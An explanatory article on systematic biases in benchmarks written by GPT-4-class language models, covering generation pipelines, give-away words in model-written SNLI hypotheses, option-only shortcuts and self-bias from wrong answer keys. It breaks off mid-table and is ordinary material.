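# Biases in benchmarks written by GPT-4-class language models

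## What is a model-generated benchmark, and what counts as bias in it?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. People used to write nearly all the questions or take them from exams, but many benchmarks now contain material written by a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. In a *generated benchmark*, a language model, called the *generator*, wrote some or all of the questions, passages or answer key. Bias in a benchmark means a systematic error in what the scores measure, though writers on AI also use the word for social stereotypes. The generator's habits of wording, topic and error can end up in the test and raise the scores of every system or only some.

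*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 31.2% contained items written by a language model. Most benchmarks combined items from several sources. Of the 445, 43.3% had new items that people wrote by hand, and 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks.

### Items, answer key and scoring rule

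Bean and colleagues define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability nobody can measure directly. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its items are the word problems, its answer key is the correct number for each, and its scoring rule gives credit only for an exact match. Exact matching is the most common scoring rule, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review. For answers with no fixed key, such as essays, some benchmarks use a *model judge*, a language model that grades them.

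A model can supply all or some of any of these parts. For *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 proposed wrong answer options, and a human annotator checked each one. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write both the questions and the answers for about 4,000 items.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a less obvious case. Its questions come largely from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote six more wrong options for each. Experts then removed options that were actually correct, and logged 1,953 such cases among the MMLU questions alone. So in a typical ten-option question, a language model wrote six of the nine wrong answers. Yet Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, use MMLU-Pro as one of the human-annotated standards against which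 they check their own generated tests.

### Why people generate tests

The most obvious reason to generate a benchmark with a model is cost. Yuan and colleagues' BenchMaker system produces each item in roughly 0.4 minutes for about half a US cent, so a 500-item test costs about $2.50.

Older benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell the models apart reliably. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to the error. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends on a cautious formula, which treats a test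 of 10,000 items as if it had only 100. With the full item count, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation band, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Fully synthetic benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also newer, so it is too early to credit synthetic generation for the difference.

MMLU shows the problem in practice. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on it, and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

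The third reason is that nobody has written the test a user needs. For *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) searched all 1,451 task definitions in a leading collection of text benchmarks and found none on library cataloguing. SHELF fills this gap with 62,899 documents from 25 models. Its software can also write new documents after a future model's training has ended, so the model cannot have memorised them.

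### GPT-4-class generators

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A *GPT-4-class model* is a model of roughly GPT-4's ability from between 2023 and early 2025, such as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that the "GPT-4 barrier" had been broken. By then, 18 organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, according to the passage that OODA Loop reprinted.

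Newer models have since overtaken the whole class. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to a user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company shut off gpt-4-0125-preview, apparently the version AutoBencher used, on 26 March 2026.

Model-generated benchmarks stay in use after newer models replace their generators. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) evaluates a new model family on MMLU-Pro, which includes wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes experiments on 9,417 of MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, with 8,004 of them used as training data, so those wrong options now affect what some newer models learn as well as how they score. Once a company withdraws a generator, outsiders can no longer use it to write more items or test it on the benchmark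 it helped create. Newer models are now used to write benchmarks too, and *BenchBench* (2026) measures how well models do this.

### Causal and masked language models

GPT-4 is a *causal language model*, which learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A *masked language model*, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

Take the sentence "The river froze overnight", with one token per word. A causal model works from left to right and gives the sentence a probability by multiplying four predictions:

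P(The) × P(river | The) × P(froze | The river) × P(overnight | The river froze)

The bar means "given". When the model predicts "froze", its only context is "The river". A masked model gets "The river ____ overnight" and can use "overnight" as a clue. "Causal" refers only to this reading order, not to cause and effect.

The difference matters because GPT-4 also writes from left to right, picking each token from those it assigns a high probability. Other causal models may therefore assign its text a high probability too (low *perplexity*), which might make its questions easier for them than for masked models.

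### Three errors that go by one name

Suppose three systems take a generated reading test. System A, a causal model, wrote the test. System B is a causal model from another company, and system C is a masked model. The scores below are invented, and the first column shows scores on a sound test of the same skill from an independent source.

| System | Independent reference | All scores rise | Only the generator gains | Causal models gain |
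|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (causal, wrote the test) | 70 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| B (causal) | 73 | 81 | 73 | 81 |
| C (masked) | 75 | 83 | 75 | 75 |

If the questions are too easy, every system in this simplified example gains eight points. A's score of 78 then overstates its real ability, but C still comes first. In practice, a system already at 96 could gain only four points, so easy questions also narrow the gaps at the top. If only the generator gains, A moves from last to first. This is *self-bias*, and it may extend to related models, such as others from the same company. If causal models gain as a type, C falls from first to last while A and B stay three points apart, so a study that tested only A and B would show only a general rise.

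SHELF has evidence on the first two. Its documents often contain the words of their own subject labels, which makes them easier to classify. Bommarito found that deleting those words lowered the average score of 21 models by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, while deleting the same number of random words lowered it by 0.0004. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.987, so the leaked words had mostly raised all scores together. Bommarito also tested for family advantage by comparing how accurately four causal models classified documents written by their own model family and by others. Accuracy on their own family's documents ranged from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher, with no consistent direction.

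An advantage for a whole type of model is harder to establish. The best BERT-style encoder in SHELF scored 0.889 and the best causal model 0.586, but the encoder used a classifier trained on 37,795 labelled documents, while the causal models saw no labelled examples, so the gap is not evidence of bias towards either type. Bommarito also warns that neural search systems tend to rank model-written text above equivalent human text, and that using many generators does not remove the effect.

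### From task description to finished item

The simplest way to generate a test is to ask a model for it, but the results are lopsided. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4, for New York Times news on given topics. By a classifier's estimate, 68% of the articles were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. Real Times articles are also heavily concentrated in North America, so some of this skew is accurate imitation. But more of the generated tennis articles were set in Oceania than in North America, while the reverse was true of the real ones.

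Their remedy, AttrPrompt, was meant for training data. BenchMaker later adopted it for tests, usually with GPT-4o mini as the generator. Together, the two methods show the main steps of a pipeline, and bias can enter at each step.

A person describes the task, and the generator fills in whatever the description leaves open. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics, which makes a test easier for all the models tested. If GPT-4 also tends to propose topics on which it performs well, the result is self-bias.

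Yu and colleagues next asked the model which attributes matter in a news article, and kept the best suggestions by hand, such as subtopic, length, location and style. The model then listed possible values for each attribute, and a filter dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it removed "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" from the "economy" class because it fits "international business" equally well. Topics missing from the list cannot appear in the test.

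The program then draws one value per attribute at random. For the class "federal budget", a draw might be defence spending, 30 to 80 words, investigative journalism and North America. Random draws spread the items evenly, but an even spread is not realistic because newspapers do not cover six continents equally.

The generator writes the item from instructions that include the draw. In BenchMaker, the model writes a question, a line of reasoning, the options and the label, and checks each part before going on. The model's phrasing enters the benchmark at this step and may favor systems that find such phrasing familiar. Those systems need not be closely related to the generator. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong options from different models resemble one another and generally differ from those that people write.

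BenchMaker also checks each label by having the generator answer its own question several times and taking the majority answer. If that differs from the label, the model compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses one. This can catch occasional errors, but if the generator makes the same mistake consistently, the majority will agree with the wrong label, and the generator will later be marked correct for repeating the mistake. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SILENCER* that wrong labels contributed more to self-bias than topic or style did. Where possible, AutoBencher takes its answers from outside the generator's memory, using Wikipedia articles for factual questions and running Python code for mathematics.

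Selection comes last. BenchMaker rates an item's difficulty by how often the generator's own answers disagree with the label, so four disagreements in ten attempts give a difficulty of 0.4. It then shows the generator the hardest items and asks for a harder one. This selection can work against the generator because it favours questions the generator gets wrong. MMLU-Pro's filter did something similar to causal models as a group. Wang and colleagues dropped 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models, all causal, had answered correctly.

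### Valid items and difficult items

An item is *valid* if it follows its guidelines and its stated answer is correct. Difficulty is a separate property that depends on which models are tested. Li and colleagues define it as the error rate of the best one. Wrong labels can make a test look harder than it is, because correct answers are marked wrong. When Yuan and colleagues added their two label checks to a generated mathematics test, its validity score rose from 0.62 to 1.02, on a scale where the human-written original scores 1. The error rate on its hardest fifth fell from 63% to 52%. They suspect that mislabelling had caused some of the earlier errors. When they later searched for harder items, the error rate rose to 77% and validity fell to 0.93.

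Yuan and colleagues checked 80 items by hand and found 6 of them (7.5%) faulty. They also showed that such faults leave the statistical case for a ranking intact, provided that the two models being compared match the faulty answers equally often. Self-bias violates that condition. Suppose models A and B both get 80% of the valid items right, and 7.5% of the labels are wrong. If each model matches 20% of the wrong labels, both score 75.5%. If A wrote the labels and repeats its own mistakes 80% of the time, A scores 80% and B still scores 75.5%, so A leads by 4.5 points even though the two models are equally able.

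## What patterns does a model leave in the items it writes?

A test can be easy to pass without the skill it is meant to measure, even if every item has the right answer marked. If a generator tends to use certain words in items with one answer and different words in items with another, a system can score well by relying on those words. This kind of surface pattern is called an *artifact*. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured artifacts in GPT-4's writing by having language models rewrite part of a human-written dataset and then comparing the versions.

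### Rewriting SNLI with language models

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was the 2015 dataset used. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to say how the two sentences are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (*entailment*), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (*neutral*), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (*contradiction*).

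These examples come from the instructions for the crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) who wrote SNLI. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses.

Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, including the example about dogs, with a small change to fix the output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises and all of its evaluation premises, producing 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a crowdworker had written the contradiction "There are two women in the living room", while GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming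 in a pool."

The researchers then read 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The difference is five pairs, too few to show that GPT-4 labels more accurately than people, but GPT-4 did no worse overall. They agreed with all of its contradiction labels and 99% of its neutral labels, but only 84% of its entailment labels, compared with 87% of the crowdworkers'. Overall agreement was 89.7% for Llama 2 and 83.7% for Mistral. The researchers dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

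### Hiding the premise

A *partial-input test* hides the part of an item needed to answer it and checks whether the answer can still be predicted. In SNLI, the label describes how two sentences relate, so seeing only the second one, the hypothesis, should reveal little about the label. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

Proebsting and Poliak trained two kinds of classifier on hypotheses alone. One was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that here used single words and ignored their order. The other was BERT, a masked language model used here to find patterns rather than as a system under evaluation. BERT predicted the label correctly for 72% of the crowdworkers' hypotheses, 86% of Mistral's, 91% of Llama 2's and 96% of GPT-4's, which also had the most accurate labels.

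They also tried each classifier on the other writers' hypotheses. An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak's *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists BERT's accuracy for every combination:

| BERT trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowdworkers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
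| Crowdworkers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on new ones from the crowdworkers. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same cues as the crowdworkers', but more consistently.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied its hypotheses sentence by sentence from SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak compared each one with the crowdworkers' hypothesis for the same premise and label, dividing the number of words the two shared by the number of distinct words across both. The average was 0.20. They also looked through thousands of examples by hand, and the model-written hypotheses did not seem to be paraphrases. GPT-4 might still have picked up SNLI's general style in training. The researchers had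 hoped to check for contamination using models with public training data, but in early trials those models could not write accurate entailments.

### Give-away words

Some single words were enough to predict a label. Proebsting and Poliak found them with a simple formula:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In the training set GPT-4 wrote, "swimming" appears 16,281 times, and 92% of those appearances are in contradictions. Anyone who answers "contradiction" on seeing the word will therefore be right 92% of the time without reading the premise. The set has 44,543 contradictions, and about a third of them contain "swimming". In the crowdworkers' set, the most frequent word that gives away a contradiction is "sleeping", which appears 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. It appears in only about 3% of that set's contradictions.

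A word that strongly predicts a label is of little use to a classifier if the word is rare. In SNLI, "Humans" predicts entailment with a probability of 0.95 but appears only 128 times. In GPT-4's dataset, "outdoors" predicts its label with a probability of 0.97 and appears 8,182 times. Because such words are common in the generated datasets, a classifier needs only a few of them to predict many labels. A naive Bayes classifier limited to the ten most informative words still exceeded 60% accuracy on every model's dataset, but on SNLI it was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

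The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. It is easy to reuse because it contradicts almost any photo of people on dry land. Each item is valid on its own, so the overuse is only apparent when the items are counted together.

The set-up encouraged this repetition. SNLI's crowdworkers had an FAQ with instructions not to reuse the same sentence, but the models handled each premise in a separate request, with no record of their earlier output. SNLI also had many writers, while each generated set had one, so the comparison partly reflects the number of authors. It also covers only a single prompt and unfiltered output. A pipeline that varies its instructions or removes near-duplicates might produce less repetition.

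### Artifacts in human writing

Human writers left artifacts in SNLI long before GPT-4 existed. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label, and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres.

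Gururangan and colleagues traced the patterns to shortcuts that let crowdworkers write quickly. To write an entailment, workers made the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a motive or a detail. For a contradiction, they negated something or said the people in the photo were asleep. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction. Length also helped predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of entailments had seven tokens or fewer, while half of all hypotheses with twelve or more were neutral.

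These artifacts probably inflated scores. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test items by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got them right, then tested three leading systems of the time, which saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the items it got wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the latter items are harder for other reasons, but the researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress.

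Cleaning up such a dataset afterwards is not easy either. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, where it becomes a clue that the answer is *not* contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the patterns across labels, because the individual items are not wrong.

GPT-4 differs from the crowdworkers mainly in repeating itself more often. Gururangan and colleagues noted that even the words that best predicted SNLI's labels were not very frequent, which they took as a sign that workers used many different strategies.

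### Which patterns survive a change of generator

A benchmark builder can remove an artifact specific to one generator by switching to another. Proebsting and Poliak's word lists contain many such artifacts. GPT-4 wrote about people going to the pool or the library, Llama 2 wrote about celebrities signing autographs, and Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Mistral also used "may" and "could" to mark neutral hypotheses, and these words are not among the leading give-aways for the other two models.

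Other words signal the same label in more than one dataset. "Outdoors" signals entailment in all three generated sets. "Friends" signals a neutral hypothesis in GPT-4's and Mistral's sets, and "practicing" does so in GPT-4's and Llama 2's. "Cat" signals contradiction in GPT-4's and Llama 2's sets, as "cats" does in SNLI, possibly because so many of the original photos show dogs.

Testing a classifier on other models' hypotheses gives a rough measure of how much their patterns overlap. BERT trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scores 96% on GPT-4's, 73% on Llama 2's and 68% on Mistral's. Guessing would give 33%, so BERT keeps more than half of its advantage over chance on the other models' hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models may have biases in common. But BERT trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scores almost as well on the Llama 2 and Mistral sets (70% and 65%), so most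 of the overlap need not be specific to machine-written text.

The patterns more likely come from the task, the photo captions and the instructions, which all the writers shared. "There" and "outdoors", which signal entailment in GPT-4's set, appear in the instructions' example of a true caption. "Sitting" and "couch", which signal contradiction in Mistral's set, appear in the example of a false one. Gururangan and colleagues had already suspected that this example influenced the crowdworkers. Switching generators while keeping the prompt would leave such patterns in place.

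The models also reproduced some of the crowdworkers' stereotypes. Proebsting and Poliak measured word associations with pointwise mutual information, log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))], which is positive when words a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "woman" was associated with "ballgown", "bikini" and "baking", and "man" with "shaving", "suit" and "mowing". In SNLI, "woman" was associated with "mascara" and "men" with "wrestling". Some associations went against stereotype. For example, Llama 2 and Mistral used "scientist" unusually often in their entailments when the premise mentioned a woman. The models mentioned race and ethnicity far less often than the crowdworkers did, and the associations for those words were unclear. Such patterns affect who appears in the test and what they are doing, even if they don't reveal any labels.

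*Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation* compared several newer models as writers of exam questions on severe short-sightedness. ChatGPT-5.4 tended to write shorter questions than DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5. The models generally received high ratings for rigour and usefulness, and differed more in the quality of their wrong options.

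### Multiple-choice questions without the question

The partial-input test for multiple-choice items hides the question and shows only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone, and scored it on items it had not trained on. The last column below divides its gain over guessing by the largest gain possible.

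| Benchmark | Who wrote the wrong options | Guessing | Options only | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | People | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | People, plus GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | People and language models | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The classifier did better still, at 61%, on a recreation of MMLU made with YourBench, a system in which a language model uses a document to write the question and every option. Chandak and colleagues think model-written options make the problem worse.

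The six options that GPT-4 Turbo added to most MMLU-Pro questions may explain why a classifier scores 41% on that test. If the classifier could recognise all six by their style, it would only have to choose among the options of an ordinary MMLU question, and it scores 39% on those. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two tests do not contain exactly the same questions. If the explanation is right, having another model write the six options might not help much, because different models tend to write similar wrong options.

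Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone after training, and 23% without training. A system new to a benchmark has had no chance to learn its peculiarities, and Chandak and colleagues caution that a model able to use a shortcut may not do so when it also has the question. The risk that a system relies on shortcuts is greater if it was trained on similar items, including MMLU-Pro itself.

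The same gap weakens the evidence from some reassuring audits. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a hypothesis-only test in which two models scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and cites this as evidence against simple artifacts. But the models were only prompted, not trained on the dataset. A prompted model would have no reason to associate "swimming" with contradiction, so a test like this could miss the strongest pattern in GPT-4's version of SNLI.

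### Cues that work without training

Some cues in generated questions help models that have never seen the test. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) made up an organ, the Glianorex, so no model could have learned about it beforehand. A physician wrote a short description of the organ, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded into a textbook. The same two models then wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions each scored 27%, about what guessing would give, but the language models tested averaged 64%.

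The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V3 only the options, and it scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it also had the questions. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes used exam technique, such as the rule that a highly specific answer is often right when the others are generic. At other times it applied general medical principles to the invented diseases, which is closer to real knowledge, so the 64% is not all due to artifacts. The two physicians had rated the questions' quality at 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7.

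Option length is a more familiar cue, though Griot and colleagues found no sign that DeepSeek-V3 relied on it. Human examiners also leave this cue. On 839 questions from Spanish health-profession exams, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* found that always picking the longest option gave the right answer 34.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The AI systems tested seem to have gained little from such cues, since they scored 93.2% on the questions that a classifier could solve from surface features and 91.7% on the rest.

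Weaker models may benefit more when the correct option is longer than the others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models on questions about images, with the correct option made either longer or shorter than the others. On one set of bird photos, making it longer raised accuracy by 15.5 points for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by 43.2 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A generator that tends to write longer correct options could therefore make small models look closer to large ones than they are.

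Another cue is how common an option is. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a test-taker might pick Paris just because it comes up more often. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* measured this by retrieving the five Wikipedia passages closest to each question's options taken together, and counting which option each passage resembled most. On a set of four-option science questions, choosing the most common option was right 34% of the time with the original wrong options, 39% with wrong options from Qwen3-80B, and only 19% with those from GPT-OSS-120B, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

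A language model asked to screen the items may miss faults such as a conspicuous correct answer. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Claude and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with experts on which questions were worded negatively, but neither reached significant agreement with them on whether the correct answer was conspicuous.

### When success without the question is not a flaw

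A model can sometimes have legitimate reasons for picking the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the models relied on shallow cues, such as choosing the number that looked "messiest". More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out what the question must have been. When a model guessed at the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Inferring a missing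 question takes knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. The traces passed three standard checks of faithfulness, but written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen these public questions before. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence.

Reading the traces can also show which items need repair. One question was about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

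This defence does not apply to the SNLI results. A naive Bayes classifier that uses ten words cannot infer the missing photo caption, yet it labelled more than 60% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly.

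## Does a model score higher on questions it wrote itself?

A give-away word in a question can help any model, but the model that wrote the test may have a further advantage because it chose the topics, phrased the questions and often supplied the answers. Studies of this self-bias have had mixed results. *SILENCER* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) found that models generally did better on tests they had generated themselves. Several other groups found little or no such advantage, mostly on tests whose answers came from a source other than the generator's memory.

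### Measuring the extra score

To allow for tests that are easy for everyone, Yuan and colleagues divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They then calculate the same ratio on a human-written test of the same skill and subtract it:

self-bias = (model's score / reference average, generated test) − (model's score / reference average, human-written test)

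Suppose a model scores 72% on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 60%. On the human-written test it scores 55% and they average 50%. (These numbers are invented.) Its self-bias is

0.72/0.60 − 0.55/0.50 = 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10

The model scored 10% above average on the human-written test, so it should have scored about 66% on its own test, but it scored six points higher. Self-bias in this sense is measured as a fraction of the average score, not in percentage points.

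The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each used BenchMaker to write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. The human-written references were MATH, which consists of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On tests with an average score of 60%, these would amount to about 6 and 3.5 points, respectively.

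Dividing by the average corrects for difficulty only roughly. When the average is 90%, a perfect model has a ratio of only 1.11, but when the average is 40%, a model that scores 60% has a ratio of 1.5. If a generated test is harder than the human-written one, a strong generator can seem to have self-bias when it has none, and a weak generator can seem to be biased against its own questions. Averaging over seven generators of different strength should cancel some of this error.

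### A contaminated reference

Some models did worse than expected on nearly all the generated tests, including their own. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B did so in both subjects. Yuan and colleagues suspected that these models had seen the human-written questions during training (contamination). Contamination raises a model's ratio on the human-written test, which the formula subtracts. If the model in the example had scored 60% on that test because it remembered some answers, its ratio there would have been 1.20 and its calculated self-bias would have been zero.

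A statistical method called ConStat supported the suspicion. It flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in mathematics, and the same two models plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding. But this is not independent confirmation, because ConStat uses models' scores on synthetic tests to predict their scores on the human-written one, and counts any surplus as contamination. A model that did unusually badly on the synthetic tests for some other reason would show the same surplus. MMLU-Pro is also an awkward choice for the human-written test, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of its wrong options.

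The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models. In this experiment the seven generators also served as the reference models, so their ratios on the human-written test must average exactly 1, even if some of them had been trained on its questions. Such contamination could make one model's self-bias look smaller and another's larger, but it could not change the average.

### Wording, topic and wrong labels

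Yuan and colleagues then tried to measure three possible causes separately, by changing one part of a test at a time.

To measure the effect of wording, the researchers had each model rephrase the human-written questions and kept the human answers. For topic, they had someone else rephrase and answer the questions each model had written. For wrong labels, they kept the human-written questions and had the model write the answer key. In each case they compared the model's ratio with its ratio on the original human-written test.

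| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Topic | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the measured effects, and that sum is larger than the self-bias itself, so the causes overlap or the altered tests exaggerate their effects. The label experiment probably exaggerates the effect of labels, because it had models answer questions written by people. Those may be harder for a model than its own questions, and harder questions lead to more wrong answers in the key. Even so, labels had more than three times the effect of topic in mathematics and seven times in language understanding.

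The topic figure is the least reliable. Paying people to rephrase and answer so many questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are also OpenAI models, its answer key could inflate their scores.

The small effect of wording is consistent with the evidence on artifacts. A model that rephrases a finished question keeps its content, so it does not introduce artifacts such as repeatedly writing contradictions that involve a swimming pool. The experiment tested only whether a model's own phrasing is easier for it to understand, and this seems to have little effect on its score.

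### Why a wrong label helps the model that wrote it

A generator gains from its own wrong labels because it tends to repeat the same mistakes when it takes the test. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to some question. If the model answers once to make the key and again to take the test, the chance that its two answers match is the sum of p_i(y)² over all possible answers. If model *j* makes the key, the chance of a match is the sum of p_i(y) × p_j(y). With T models, the average score when each uses its own key exceeds the average over all pairings of key-writer and test-taker by

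(1 / 2T²) × Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

Squares are never negative, so on average models do at least as well with their own keys.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and model A answers X 80% of the time while model B answers X 30% of the time. Graded against its own answer key, A has an expected score of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and B has 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Graded against the other model's key, each has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The average score with own keys is 0.63, which is 0.125 higher than the average of 0.505 over all four pairings of model and key.

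The proof holds whichever answer is right. If both models always answer correctly, their probabilities are identical and neither has an advantage. The advantage comes entirely from questions on which the models' answers differ, and on those at least one model is sometimes wrong. The proof applies to the average over models, so a single inconsistent model can score higher with another model's key. For example, if A answers X 60% of the time and B always answers X, A's expected score is 0.52 with its own key and 0.60 with B's.

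### Combining several generators

SILENCER is also the name of the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, which has several generators build a test together.

Each generator first lists attributes and their possible values, as in AttrPrompt. It then receives all the generators' lists and merges them into a broader one before writing its questions. This is meant to keep the subjects any one model tends to choose from dominating. In the next step, cross-paraphrasing, a program sends each finished question to a randomly chosen generator for rewording. In label calibration, all the generators answer the question, and the model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning before assigning a label.

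The last step pools the tests and gives some generators more weight than others. A user who needs a generated test usually has no human-written one to compare it with, so the pool itself serves as the reference. The program starts with equal weights and scores each model on the weighted pool. It then correlates those scores with the models' scores on each generator's own test. A generator with a higher correlation gets more weight, and one with a negative correlation gets almost none. The program repeats this until the weights settle. If three generators ended with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they would contribute 45, 40 and 15 questions to a test of 100.

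Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting generators by their accuracy or by a direct estimate of their self-bias, but those weights tracked the true self-bias less well. Weighting by agreement with the pool makes sense only if the generators have different biases. If most of them shared a bias, the pool would have it too, and a generator without it would get less weight.

Across three tasks and two methods of writing questions, the full procedure cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. Yuan and colleagues also added the steps one at a time, with BenchMaker writing the questions, and the table lists the self-bias that remained. The third task, commonsense reasoning, used HellaSwag as its human-written reference, and the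 reference models now came from a larger group of 16.

| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
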